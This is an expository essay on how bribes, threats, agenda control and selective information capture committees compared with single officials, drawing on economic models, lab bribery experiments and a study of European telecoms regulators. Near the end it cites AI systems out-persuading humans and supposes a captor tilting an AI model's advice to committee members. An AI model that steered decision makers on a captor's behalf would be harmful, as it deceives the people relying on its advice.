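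Keeping members' names secret protects a committee only if the captor has to pay everyone it made an offer to, including people who turn out not to be members. If the names come out after the decision, or members can prove that they served, the captor can promise money only to actual members, and its cost is the same as if the names had always been public. Anonymity would therefore have to be permanent, and the public could never find out who made the decision.

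Written reasons have no such drawback. Suppose members who approve a harmful project must defend it in a report, and that the worse the project is, the more this costs them. If the cost is c for each dollar of harm, the condition for no bribery becomes

μₙ/n × 1/(1 + c) ≤ S/v.

With c = 2, the committee needs only three identical members instead of nine. Requiring every member who votes yes to write a report, whatever the committee decides, deters bribery at least as well, because a member may then do the work and receive no bribe. A written justification is thus one way to create the personal burden of voting yes that protected committees in Dal Bó's model. It works only if bad projects are harder to defend than good ones, and a company can remove much of the burden by drafting the report for a friendly member.

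Threats are harder to deter than bribes of the same size, because the captor has to carry them out only if it loses. Name-Correa and Yildirim show that a captor able to make threats worth T behaves as if its stake were v + T. If T is also $900,000, the committee in the example needs 18 identical members instead of nine, or five instead of three in the exponential case. Shielding members from contact, as courts do when they sequester a jury, may be cheaper than appointing that many members.

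### Two officials who must both approve

Real officials rarely know a project's true value, and this uncertainty changes the price of a vote. In *Safety Nets against Corruption*, Felgenhauer and Grüner (2008) study two officials who each receive a separate signal about whether a project should be approved. Good and bad projects are equally common. A lobby always wants approval and pays only if the project is approved.

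Suppose each signal is right 90% of the time and each official values a correct decision at $100,000. If an official deciding alone has a negative signal, approving would cut the chance of being right from 90% to 10%, so the official wants $80,000 to approve. If two officials must both approve, neither learns anything from a yes the other was bribed to give. Each is then in the same position as an official deciding alone, so the lobby has to pay $80,000 twice.

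If either official can approve the project alone, the lobby needs to bribe only one. But that official's vote matters only when the colleague has voted no, so both signals are negative and approval would be wrong 98.8% of the time. This raises the price of that vote to about $97,600. The same prices apply to a senior official with a subordinate. Capture costs about $97,600 if the subordinate can only give advice and $160,000 if the subordinate can stop the project, compared with $80,000 without a subordinate.

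Which rule protects better depends both on these prices and on how often the lobby would win without paying. Honest officials approve 59% of projects if either can do so alone, and 50% if both must agree. The lobby therefore starts bribing when approval is worth about $238,000 to it under the looser rule and $320,000 under unanimity. If officials' signals are right only 80% of the time, it starts at about $260,000 under the looser rule and $240,000 under unanimity. Unanimity protects better only when the signals are more than roughly 82% accurate.

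Felgenhauer and Grüner conclude that institutions making high-stakes decisions should accept a poorer use of information in return for protection from lobbies. Their model may understate this loss. Two equally reliable signals cancel out when they disagree, so two officials who pool their evidence are right 90% of the time, exactly as often as one. Unanimity therefore loses only the slight benefit of approving when the evidence is balanced, whereas a larger committee has much more information to lose.

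### What it costs to give everyone a veto

Under unanimity, a member's vote changes the outcome only if everyone else votes yes. In a committee of three, two other yes votes suggest that both colleagues saw favourable evidence, so a member who saw unfavourable evidence has a reason to doubt it and vote yes too. Feddersen and Pesendorfer analysed this problem for juries in 1998, and Louis-Sidois and Musolff cite them as finding that unanimity makes information harder to combine.

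A small calculation shows how much damage this can do. Three members are each right 70% of the time, half of all projects are good, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Let r be the probability that a member with unfavourable evidence votes yes anyway. Each member then votes for a good project with probability 0.7 + 0.3r and for a bad one with probability 0.3 + 0.7r. The members' behaviour is stable when someone with unfavourable evidence is indifferent between yes and no:

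0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3r)² = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7r)².

This gives r = 0.31. With twelve members the exponent is 11 and r rises to 0.82.

| Committee | Bad projects approved | Good projects approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 member | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 members, majority | 22% | 78% | 78% |
| 3 members, unanimity | 14% | 50% | 68% |
| 12 members, unanimity | 21% | 52% | 66% |

Three members who must be unanimous make slightly worse decisions overall than one member alone. Adding nine more members makes bad projects more likely to pass, even though each new member has a veto, because members rely more and more on one another's judgement. They can avoid this if they want the same thing and discuss their evidence honestly before voting, although a bribed member would have a strong reason to mislead the others. Unanimity may still be worthwhile if approving a bad project is much worse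 than rejecting a good one. Name-Correa and Yildirim expect a rule less strict than unanimity to work best when members need to combine what they know.

Under unanimity, a larger committee also gives a captor who wants to delay or prevent an approval more members to choose from. If each member has an independent 20% risk of capture, the chance that at least one is captured rises from about 49% in a committee of three to 87% in a committee of nine. The composition effect now helps the captor, who can block an approval through the most corruptible member instead of having to satisfy the least corruptible one to win it. Name-Correa and Yildirim consider only captors who want approval, so their case for large unanimous committees omits this risk.

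The American union leader Jimmy Hoffa went to prison for trying to bribe jurors on a federal jury, which must be unanimous to convict. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, an early draft of a paper by Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), describes how his associates approached several jurors before a 1962 trial that ended without a conviction. They offered surprisingly little (one juror was promised help with a promotion) and continued after another juror had reported an attempt. The draft presents this as an example of buying a broad majority with small bribes, but a single juror could have prevented a conviction, so the other approaches may simply have been insurance.

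Dal Bó also warns that giving every member a veto would make most real committees ineffective, and suggests two compromises. One applies when some members are known to be incorruptible, because the threshold then only has to be high enough to require every corruptible member's vote. In a committee of nine with two incorruptible members, requiring seven votes is enough to prevent a briber from buying the decision for free, and three members can block a proposal.

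The other compromise lets a committee that normally decides by majority hold a secret vote, once members know the captor's offer, on whether to require unanimity instead. Members who see that the captor is about to get their votes for nothing will want to switch, so the captor has to pay enough of them to prevent it. For the three neighbours who would each lose $50,000, capture costs $50,000 if all three must agree to switch, $100,000 if two must, and $150,000 if any one of them can insist on it. The last rule protects best against the developer, but it also lets any neighbour demand unanimity and then veto a sale that the other two want.

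### Who should see the votes

In much of the theory of vote buying, secrecy protects a committee because a captor who can't see votes can't pay for them. Louis-Sidois and Musolff's 2019 draft compares three levels of disclosure, assuming that members coordinate against the captor as far as they can. For a committee of seven that needs four votes, with losses spread evenly between 0 and 1, the draft's formulas give a capture cost of about 1.18 if individual votes are public and 4 if the committee publishes only its decision.

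Publishing only the number of yes votes falls between publishing each member's vote and full secrecy, but much closer to full secrecy. The captor can promise every member the same payment, which rises, dips and rises again as the number of yes votes increases. One such scheme in the draft costs 3.86. There may be cheaper ones, but the example suggests that most of the danger comes from attaching names to votes.

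Felgenhauer (2003) similarly argues that in an open meeting, members can earn a lobby's reward by voting its way even when their votes don't decide the outcome. In a larger committee, each member is less likely to change the outcome and so has less to lose by voting insincerely. Enlarging a committee may therefore help only if it meets in private. Felgenhauer and Grüner (2008), in *Committees and Special Interests*, find that restricting what lobbies can see may reduce their influence even when two lobbies oppose each other, because their efforts don't cancel out.

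The case for public votes depends on an audience that can reward or punish members. Dal Bó compares two committees of three whose members lose their jobs if the public catches them approving a bad project. If votes are secret, the public sees only the decision, so it dismisses all three members. The captor can pay only for the outcome, so it must compensate two members for the bad decision and the lost job. If votes are public, only those who voted yes lose their jobs, but the captor can use pivotal offers.

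If each member loses $50,000 from the bad decision and the job is worth $5,000, capture costs $110,000 under secret voting and $15,000 under public voting. If the job is worth $120,000, capture costs $340,000 under either system. So the threat to dismiss a whole committee raises the price of capture when the captor can't see the votes, but is useless when the captor can.

In this comparison, public voting never makes bribery more expensive, but it lets voters or appointers keep the honest members and replace the others, so the committee improves over time. Dal Bó therefore recommends public votes where members have a lot to lose personally, roughly twice the harm the bad decision itself would do them, and where the people judging them can recognise a good vote. Otherwise publicity may only expose members to the wrong pressure. Dal Bó noted in 2004 that the Bank of England and the Federal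 Reserve published their votes, while the European Central Bank, whose board members might feel pressure from their home countries, kept its votes secret.

Whether votes are public can also matter when nobody is paying for them. In *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, Mattozzi and Nakaguma study members who differ in competence and bias and care about their careers. Public voting restrains the biases of competent members, while secret voting restrains those of incompetent ones. Public voting leads to better decisions when biases are large, and their experiments are consistent with this. So if a captor gets strongly biased people appointed, publishing their votes may lead to better decisions than keeping them secret.

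The disagreement is mostly about who observes the votes. Secrecy looks best if the only interested observer is a captor with money, and publicity looks better the more members care about the opinion of well-informed outsiders. How well the votes stay secret matters as much, because members who want to be paid can show a captor their ballot papers or describe what happened in the room. The captor then knows how everyone voted while the public doesn't, and Dal Bó points out that publishing the votes would at least give the public the same information.

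Secret voting also hides evidence of possible capture. Without a record of how the federal communications commissioner who later joined Comcast had voted, outsiders could not have asked whether that commissioner had been captured.

Combining secret ballots with unanimity is especially risky. An approval shows that every member voted yes, so the secret ballot hides nothing from a captor who wanted the project approved. A captor who wants to stop a project can promise one member a payment if it fails, without needing to see the vote. Because a rejection doesn't reveal who voted no, nobody else can tell which member blocked it.

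## Steering a committee through its agenda and its information

Bribes and threats give members a reason to vote against their own judgement. A captor may also get the result it wants even if every member votes honestly, by controlling which questions they vote on or what they know when they vote.

In the 1970s Charles Plott and Michael Levine used the order of votes to steer their large flying club's choice of aircraft toward their own preferences. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine 1978) recounts that preliminary meetings had narrowed hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members still disagreed strongly, and one meeting was to settle the matter by majority vote. The meeting couldn't compare several hundred fleets one by one, so it needed a series of questions to narrow them down, and Plott and Levine had a chance to shape that agenda.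 After studying the same effect in the laboratory, Plott and Levine concluded that controlling the agenda can, in some circumstances, be enough to control a group's decision. They did not yet know how wide that range of circumstances was.

### Three members and three options

The order of votes can matter this much because a majority's preferences may form a cycle. Suppose a committee of three must decide whether to allow the full release of a new AI model, allow its release only to selected users, or delay it.

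| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release | Limited release | Delay |
| B | Limited release | Delay | Release |
| C | Delay | Release | Limited release |

A and C prefer release to limited release. A and B prefer limited release to delay, and B and C prefer delay to release. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so whoever decides the order of the votes can pick the winner.

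| First vote | Winner then faces | Result if members vote for what they prefer each time | Result if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or limited release | Delay | Delay | Limited release |
| Limited release or delay | Release | Release | Delay |
| Delay or release | Limited release | Limited release | Release |

In the first row, A would like to vote for release but can see that release would then lose to delay, A's last choice. If A votes for limited release instead, that option wins the first vote and beats delay in the second. A's foresight changes the result but does not protect the committee, because a chair who expects it can choose a different order of votes.

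A single decision maker with any of these three rankings would pick their own favourite regardless of the order in which the options came. Leaving out an option, however, can change an individual's choice as well as a committee's. If nobody puts release on the agenda, A has to settle for limited release.

Circles like this one may be uncommon. If each of three members is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, only 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, produce a circle. This one depends on C ranking limited release last, perhaps because it takes on some risk without letting outside researchers examine the model. If C preferred limited release to full release, limited release would win in every order. More generally, there is no circle if the options lie on a single scale, from permissive to strict, and each member prefers whatever is closer to their own position. Dasgupta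 and Maskin show that where circles can't arise, majority rule also gives members no reason to misstate their preferences. Even without a circle, the chair could make delay win by leaving limited release off the agenda.

A chair can have more power when members see how their colleagues vote. Fischbacher and Schudy (2010) let one member of each experimental committee set the order of the proposals, and found that this member benefited most when individual votes were visible. Members can then return a favour by supporting a colleague who voted for their own proposal, so a chair gains from deciding whose proposal comes first.

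Members may not notice or mind the steering. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob report later experiments in which an organiser could move group decisions towards its own preferences through subcommittees, chairs and voting rules. The participants thought the procedure was fair. A captor who works this way may therefore face fewer complaints than one who offers money.

### How far an agenda can lead

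A chair can do only limited harm with three options, but can do more when a policy has several parts that can each vary by degrees. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that majority preferences then generally form cycles that include almost every possible policy. A chain of majority votes can therefore lead from almost any starting policy to almost any other, including policies that every member likes less than the starting point. The proof assumes that members' preferences vary smoothly and that no two members have the same preferences, even over small changes.

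In a simple example, a company has three safety teams, and each committee member cares only about the size of one of them. The chair proposes a series of staffing plans.

| Plan | A's team | B's team | C's team | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| First proposal | 40 | 40 | 0 | A and B |
| Second proposal | 50 | 0 | 10 | A and C |
| Third proposal | 0 | 10 | 20 | B and C |

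Each proposal passes by two votes to one, with a different pair of members gaining each time, yet every team ends up smaller and the company cuts its safety staff from 90 to 30. This can't happen to a single decision maker with consistent preferences, because someone who accepts only changes they consider improvements never ends up worse off by their own standards.

McKelvey's theorem proves that such a chain exists, but not that a real chair could follow it. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists the conditions the chair would need. The chair must know every member's preferences and be free to make as many proposals as it likes, however much they differ. Members must vote for even the slightest improvement and consider each vote separately, without looking ahead or colluding. The existing policy must not return for the final vote.

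That last condition often fails, because parliamentary procedure in Britain and America normally puts the existing policy to a vote last. In the staffing example, all three members would then vote to restore the starting plan. The chair could still propose 40, 40 and 0, which beats the starting plan directly, so the rule limits the chair's advantage without removing it.

Feld and colleagues also find that outcomes tend to stay near the centre of the members' views. On a map of possible policies, each member's ideal is a point. A median line has no more than half of these points on either side, and the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every median line. The yolk is small when members' ideals balance around a common centre. One vote can move the policy away from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius, so moving it ten radii farther out takes at least five votes. A chair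 who wants an extreme result may need an implausibly long meeting, or proposals that swing wildly from one side to the other.

Members who think ahead can protect themselves better if the chair must announce the whole agenda in advance, because they can work backwards from the last vote. They find it harder to resist a chair who can choose each proposal after seeing the previous result. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) show that in many settings such a chair gets the outcome he or she most wants, even when members foresee every step.

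In the AI committee example, suppose the company may release its model unless the committee decides otherwise, and B is in the chair with time for two proposals. B first proposes delay. If this passes, B will propose limited release, which beats delay. If it fails, B will propose delay again and win, because B and C both prefer it to release. The first vote is therefore a choice between limited release, if the proposal passes, and delay, if it fails. So A votes for the proposal even though delay is A's last choice, and C votes against it even though delay is C's first choice. It passes with the votes of A and B, and B ends up with limited release, B's first choice. B has this power because only B can make proposals, and letting A or C make the last one would weaken it.

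### Strategic votes and bought votes

A's vote for delay is an example of strategic voting, which no reasonable voting rule can prevent entirely. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved this result, known as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers voting rules that leave nothing to chance, allow at least three outcomes and let members hold any preferences. Under every such rule, either one member dictates the result or a member can sometimes do better by misstating their preferences.

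The theorem involves no captor, though it is easy to misread as a result about capture because writers on voting call this behaviour manipulation. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses the word purely as a technical term for misreporting one's own preferences. The theorem also does not show how often such situations arise.

The theorem's exception for dictators doesn't favour single decision makers either. A dictator has no reason to disguise what they want, but a captor can still bribe, threaten or mislead them. The theorem also doesn't apply when a committee can only approve or reject. Under majority rule with two options, a member whom nobody has paid or threatened can't gain by voting for the option they like less.

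Strategic voting matters to capture mainly because it affects how outsiders interpret votes. A member who votes against their known preferences may have sold the vote, or may be trying to prevent something worse. A captured member can also help a captor by voting for an option that neither of them wants, if this eliminates a stronger rival to the captor's preferred option before the final vote.

### Choosing what members learn

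When the committee can only say yes or no to a proposal, a captor can still influence what members believe about it without lying. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies someone who wants a proposal approved and chooses which tests to run on it. Everyone knows how the tests work and sees the results, and members draw the correct conclusions from them. A board that relies on reports commissioned by the chief executive is in a similar position.

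Suppose a project will harm one of three members, each with equal probability. That member will lose 8 and the other two will gain 1 each. Without further information, each member expects to lose 2, so all three vote no. If the captor reveals who the loser will be, the other two vote yes and the project always passes, although the three members together lose 6.

A member deciding alone is harder to persuade. They will approve only if their own chance of being the loser is at most 1/9, since 8/9 × 1 − 1/9 × 8 = 0. The captor's best test always gives a favourable result when someone else would lose, and also does so a quarter of the time when this member would. The favourable result then appears with probability

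2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 75%,

and the member turns out to be the loser in exactly one ninth of those cases. No test can do better.

A committee that must be unanimous would never approve, because each member votes yes only if their chance of being the loser is 1/9 or less, and the three chances add up to 1. A single decision maker who weighs all three members' interests wouldn't approve either, because their combined payoff is −6 whoever loses.

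In this example the majority knows what it is doing and gains at the third member's expense. But the danger does not come only from selfish members. Alonso and Câmara show that a majority can suffer from the captor's tests even when all members would agree if they knew the truth.

To see how, suppose an AI model has a 50% chance of being sound and otherwise has one of three equally likely flaws. Each of the three committee members worries most about a different flaw. If a sound model is released, every member gains 2. If a flawed one is released, the member most worried about that flaw loses 9 and the others lose 1 each. With full information, all three would approve a sound model and reject a flawed one. With no further information, each expects a release to bring a loss of about 0.83 and votes no.

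The company now arranges tests that always rule out two of the flaws and leave the third open. When the model is sound, the flaw left open is equally likely to be any of the three. After every report, the model is still as likely to be flawed as sound, but the two members whose main worries the tests ruled out expect to gain 0.5 from approving it. They outvote the third member, so the committee approves every model, including all the flawed ones. Although every report is true, each member loses 0.83 on average.

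The table gives the highest chance of approval a captor can achieve in each example.

| Who decides | Project that always harms one member | Model that may be flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Three members by majority | 100% | 100% |
| One member with only their own interests in mind | 75% | 91% |
| Three members by unanimity | 0% | 77% |
| One person who weighs all three members' interests | 0% | 77% |

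How committees compare with individuals therefore depends on what the individual cares about. Majority rule does worst in both examples because the captor can assemble a different pair of supporters for each result. The captor has no such choice with an individual, and an individual who considers everyone's interests resists as well as a committee that must be unanimous. A selfish individual does only slightly better than majority rule when the model may be flawed.

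Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, the captor's tests never leave a majority better off than if the members had voted without them. Under unanimity, nobody is worse off, because the tests have to satisfy every member. If members rank the possible findings in the same order and would agree once they knew the truth, they all prefer unanimity to any lower threshold. However, members in the model have no private evidence, so it omits one drawback of unanimity, which is that the rule can waste such evidence.

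A committee might instead threaten to reject anything submitted without complete tests. Alonso and Câmara doubt that members would carry out the threat. If the tests are incomplete but encouraging, a majority will prefer to approve, and the minority would struggle to prove in court that the evidence was insufficient. A voting threshold is easier to enforce, and so is a list of required tests written by someone other than the company, although members would still need to resist waiving it.

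The captor can also achieve the same result through an adviser. In a variation on the model, it chooses an adviser from people with known views and shows that person the evidence privately. The best choice is someone who favours the proposal less than the captor does but more than the members do. Such an adviser is sympathetic enough to help the captor while still being credible enough to influence the vote, and the advice can indicate which members ought to approve. Members who check only for financial ties to the company could easily miss the adviser's leaning towards the proposal.

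### Persuading one member through another

The results of these tests are public, but a captor often talks to members separately. In *Consensus Building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) advise the sponsor of a proposal to give information selectively to key members and let them persuade others. They call this a persuasion cascade.

Suppose a sponsor needs votes from both A and B, and B will approve only if the proposal has at least a 60% chance of being good for B. If B knows that 70% of proposals that are good for A are also good for B, then A's informed support is enough to convince B, and the sponsor can give the detailed evidence to A alone. If the figure is only 55%, B will want to see the evidence too, and it may not persuade B.

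Caillaud and Tirole find that agreement among members helps the sponsor. In Alonso and Câmara's examples, disagreement helps the captor, who can use different test results to satisfy different majorities. Choosing members with varied interests therefore makes it harder for a captor to persuade one member through another, but gives a captor who controls the tests more coalitions to choose from. Varied interests protect a committee better if every member sees the same evidence and the captor didn't choose it.

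AI could make it much easier to persuade committee members separately. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems persuaded people in conversation more effectively than debate champions did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children. Judging technical evidence on a committee is very different from deciding whether to give to charity, so experts may be harder to persuade. Still, a captor with such a system could prepare a separate case for every member with little extra effort, and would not have to find the member whom the others follow.

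Members may also ask an AI model for advice themselves, and several may ask the same one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a captor has tilted a model's advice in its favour, and that each member follows tilted advice 80% of the time and otherwise votes against the captor. A single decision maker would side with the captor 8% of the time. A majority of three members who all consult the same model would do so 9% of the time, because if the advice is tilted, at least two of them will probably follow it. If each member consults a different model, and the captor's chances of tilting them are independent, the risk falls to 1.8%. Models from different companies may still share some errors if their training data overlap, so the benefit of using several would probably be smaller than this.

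## One official or several: bribery experiments and European telecoms regulators

In the models, whether a group is easier to capture than an individual depends on what its members care about, what they know about one another and what a captor can promise them. Experiments can show what people do when they hold the same power alone or together. Most bribery experiments that make this comparison study the four-eyes principle, which requires a second official to approve a decision before it takes effect. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, describes it as one of the best-known official recommendations against corruption, although it had neither theory nor evidence behind it.

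Two officials who must both sign are a committee of two with a unanimity rule. If each would give way 25% of the time and they decide independently, both would give way only about 6% of the time.

### Two officials and a briber

Schikora tested this on 192 participants in Munich, with instructions that never mentioned corruption. In each round, a briber with 12 units, worth five euro cents each, decides how many to send to an official. The experimenter triples whatever the briber sends, because money presumably matters more to an official than to a wealthy company. An official who rejects the bribe keeps only the original sum, and the rest goes to the public. An official who accepts keeps the tripled sum and then decides whether to do the briber a favour. The favour gives the briber 16 units and costs the official 4 and the public 24. Other participants in the room represented the public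 in most sessions, and donations to Doctors without Borders did in the rest.

The official does not have to return the favour. In the last of the ten rounds, an official who cares only about money would take the bribe and do nothing in return. Both players can foresee this, so the official has no reason to cooperate in the ninth round or any earlier one, and a selfish briber would never pay. Corruption in this game therefore depends on trust between people who stay together for all ten rounds.

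When two officials share the decision, they first choose separately. If they disagree, they see each other's choice and choose again. If they still disagree, they can exchange written messages for one minute. After that, either can stop the deal by refusing. The last column of the table gives the average bribe divided by the success rate, which is what bribers spent for each favour they received.

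| Who decides | Average bribe | Rounds in which the briber got the favour | Spending per favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official, always with the same briber | 3.18 | 25% | 12.7 |
| One official, alternating between two bribers | 3.16 | 25% | 12.6 |
| Two officials, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 3.58 | 47% | 7.6 |
| Two officials who split the tripled bribe | 4.15 | 42% | 9.9 |

Adding a second official with a veto made corruption much more common. The last row, where the officials split the bribe, comes closest to a real committee, because a captor normally has to divide the money among more people. Splitting the bribe reduced corruption by only five percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Bribers offered more when the officials had to share, but still spent about a fifth less per favour than with one official.

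Most of the increase in corruption came after the officials saw that they disagreed. Both officials sided with the briber from the start in 24% of rounds with full bribes and 22% with split bribes. If those first choices had been final, adding a second official would have left corruption roughly where it was with one. But officials who at first disagreed ended up doing the favour 73% of the time with full bribes and 53% of the time with split bribes, even though the one who objected could have blocked it.

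Discussion can't be the whole explanation. The same figures imply that about 40% of first choices in pairs favoured the briber, compared with 25% of single officials' decisions. Officials in pairs were therefore more willing to help the briber even before they discussed that round's favour. They may have learned from earlier rounds what their colleague wanted, or they may have minded less because somebody else would share the decision.

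Schikora also sorted the 132 statements that officials sent one another. About 39% argued for keeping the profitable relationship going, and most of these came before a successful deal. Another 8% recommended refusing this time so that the briber would pay more next time. Only 12% mentioned the harm to others, and most of those also included an argument about profit. When someone raised the harm, an argument for cooperating with the briber usually followed in the same conversation. But about 16 such statements are too few to show that moral arguments generally fail in groups.

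The pairs followed the advice to hold out for more. This table gives the estimated chance that a bribe of a given size succeeded.

| Bribe | One official | Two officials who split it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 7% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% |
| 6 | 39% | 47% |
| 8 | 56% | 70% |
| 10 | 72% | 90% |

Pairs were harder to bribe than individuals when the bribe was small, but easier when it was large. Schikora concludes that two people are better than one at working out which strategy will earn them the most over ten rounds.

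This explanation makes the result less general. A deal counts as failed whether the official refuses the bribe or takes it and does nothing, so pairs may have been more likely to do what they were bribed to do without being any less honest. Capture depends on that reliability, since an official who takes the money and still decides properly has not been captured. But a captor who can pay on delivery, as in Dal Bó's model, doesn't need to trust anyone and would gain less from dealing with a pair. The result is more relevant to captors who must pay in advance, as FirstEnergy did when it paid Sam Randazzo before he joined the Ohio commission.

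### When the officials can talk

A larger experiment had similar results. Bühren, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, compared groups with individuals in China and Germany. The dataset, which Li, Bühren and Frank (2015) published as *Converted data*, covers 504 students at universities in Kassel and Nankai. In both countries, groups offered and accepted bribes more readily than individuals did, except that German women behaved less corruptly in groups than alone. In Germany, all-female groups were the most honest and all-male groups the most corrupt, while in China mixed groups were more corrupt than all-female or all-male ones. Because these patterns differed between the two countries, the experiment doesn't support a general rule for choosing a committee's members.

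Two later studies found that the four-eyes principle can work. In an experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), which Verbel (2024) summarises in *Easier Together*, two people had to agree before they could offer a bribe. The rule made no difference when they played once but reduced bribery when they played repeatedly. Since the second person was on the briber's side, the experiment is better evidence about companies' internal controls than about oversight bodies.

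Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that the four-eyes principle significantly reduced corruption because it increased uncertainty. But the benefit disappeared when the deal went through an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe the official would accept. A lobbyist who used to work for a regulator might have similar knowledge. If so, a committee whose members' views are well known to insiders would lose much of the protection that a second vote provided in this experiment.

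The conflicting results may partly reflect whether participants could talk to each other. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) noticed that they could in Schikora's experiment and in the Chinese and German one, but not in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's. Horten therefore ran an experiment with 177 people at the University of Passau in which two officials always had to agree, but only some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first. A firm could offer each official 2 units, which would double the official's income for that round. If both accepted, the firm's income doubled from 6 to 12.

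| | Both accept | Only one accepts | Both refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials cannot talk | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Officials can chat | 41% | 21% | 38% |

Talking hardly changed how often an individual official accepted a bribe (50% of the time without the chat, 52% with it). It mostly made the two officials agree more often. Without the chat, they acted as if they were deciding independently, so both accepted a quarter of the time. If talking had made them agree every time, both would have accepted about half the time, and the second official would have added no protection.

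This is weak evidence by itself. It comes from a student's seminar paper, the participants received snacks instead of money, the harm to society was a torn sheet of blank paper, and no version had a single official. Still, it shows how a committee can become easier to capture without any member becoming more corrupt. Calculations that assume independent votes no longer hold when members talk, just as they don't when members share a funder or a source of information.

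Agreement between officials can also work against a captor. At least one official accepted the bribe 75% of the time when the pair couldn't talk and 62% of the time when they could. A captor who needed only one of the two might therefore have done worse with a pair that talked, although the officials could have behaved differently if one acceptance had been enough.

In Schikora's experiment, discussion tended to settle disagreements between the officials in the briber's favour. The difference from Horten's results may be due to how long the players stayed together. Schikora's officials faced the same briber ten times and could lose future income by refusing. Horten reshuffled the groups after every round, so there was no relationship to protect. Regulators who supervise the same few companies for years are more like Schikora's officials.

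### Sharing the blame

Lambsdorff (2015), in *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust*, gives other reasons why a second signature might fail. Two officials who work together develop sympathy for each other, so one may ignore the other's misconduct and then become involved in it. Each can also feel less responsible, since the other could have intervened. And a rule that treats everyone as a suspect may weaken honest officials' pride in doing their job well. Lambsdorff accepts that the four-eyes principle is useful for nuclear weapons and bank vaults, where the danger is one person acting alone, but concludes that it doesn't reduce corruption. That was a strong conclusion to draw from a few laboratory studies, and the finding by Fan and colleagues has since weakened it.

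Verbel tested the idea of shared responsibility more directly, with 174 students in Nottingham. Three people each start with 100 units, worth £10. In the bribery game, a citizen can offer an official a bribe. If the official accepts, the two of them end up with 120 each and the third person with 60. In a second game, the official can produce the same result alone by embezzling the money. Of the participants, 59% accepted the bribe and 50% embezzled.

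The difference can't be due to officials thinking their decision didn't matter, because once the citizen has offered a bribe, the official alone determines the outcome in both games. In models of vote buying, by contrast, members sell their votes cheaply because they expect to lose anyway. Both effects could occur in a real committee.

Verbel attributes the difference to shared responsibility, but it could also come from a wish to return a favour or a reluctance to turn somebody down. The official shares responsibility with the briber, not with another official. In a separate survey, 45 students judged accepting the bribe and embezzling the money about equally inappropriate, so there is little sign that people considered the bribe more acceptable.

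Even if the whole difference came from shared responsibility and applied equally to committee members, its effect would depend on the voting rule. If two officials each accepted 59% of bribes independently, both would accept about 35% of the time, compared with 50% for a single official. In a three-member committee deciding by majority, the briber would succeed 63% of the time. Shared responsibility would therefore be enough to make a majority committee easier to bribe than an individual, but not enough to explain why Schikora's pairs, in which each member had a veto, did so badly.

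How the harm was distributed mattered about as much as who made the decision. In a third game, the official could take the same 20 units if two other people lost 10 each, and 60% did so. This was ten percentage points more than when one person lost 40 and another gained 20. The total harm was also smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading it out. But it suggests that officials, alone or in committees, may be easier to corrupt when no single victim loses much.

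None of these experiments tests what happens when someone tries to buy a majority and some members can be outvoted. Two other projects come closer by studying committees in which some members are already corrupt or biased. In *Corruption in Committees*, Morton and Tyran (2014) let non-experts abstain, leaving the decision to better-informed colleagues. Non-experts abstained less when the experts might be corrupt. Lower abstention improved the committee's use of information when corruption was unlikely, but didn't make up for the damage done by corrupt experts when it was likely.

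The political scientist Rebecca Morton presented related experiments in an MS2Discovery lecture, *The Dark Side of the Vote*. When members were biased, majority voting could produce worse choices than individuals made alone. Telling voters which options were popular improved their choices when a minority was biased but worsened them when a majority was. In theory, telling them which policies had worked elsewhere should have corrected the bias, but it didn't. Both results fit the earlier arithmetic, since a majority vote magnifies the typical member's leaning.

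### Broadband regulators with one director or a board

Laboratory games last about an hour and are played for stakes of a few pounds or euros. Real regulators deal for years with large companies, which can influence them through information as well as money. *Collegiality and efficiency in bureaucracy* (Bergman and Fredén, 2023) compares telecoms regulators in 33 European countries. Some of these regulators leave decisions to a single director general, while others have a board.

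Bergman and Fredén's argument depends on whether the regulated companies want the same thing. In mobile broadband, a few similar operators each build their own network or share one on commercial terms. They compete for customers but want much the same from the regulator, so the information they supply is slanted the same way. Bergman and Fredén argue that the regulator then has to find facts for itself and act firmly, and that a single director does this better.

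In fixed broadband, by contrast, the dominant company owns a network and has to let its rivals use it at regulated prices. It wants high access prices and its rivals want low ones, so each side has a reason to expose the weaknesses in the other's case. The regulator gets a fuller set of facts without having to search for them, and a board whose members have different viewpoints may be better at weighing those facts than a single official.

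To test this, Bergman and Fredén surveyed the regulators about who makes their decisions. They used multiple regression to relate the answers to broadband penetration, the share of households with a connection. They analysed the mobile and fixed markets separately and controlled for each country's judicial system and for social and economic conditions. Countries with a single director general had higher mobile penetration, but there was no such difference in the fixed market.

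This is what their theory predicts, and comparing two markets under the same regulators is a sensible design. If single directors were just more common in richer or better-run countries, we might expect both kinds of broadband to be more widespread there. But Bergman and Fredén don't observe capture, and they call the lower risk of it a tentative explanation.

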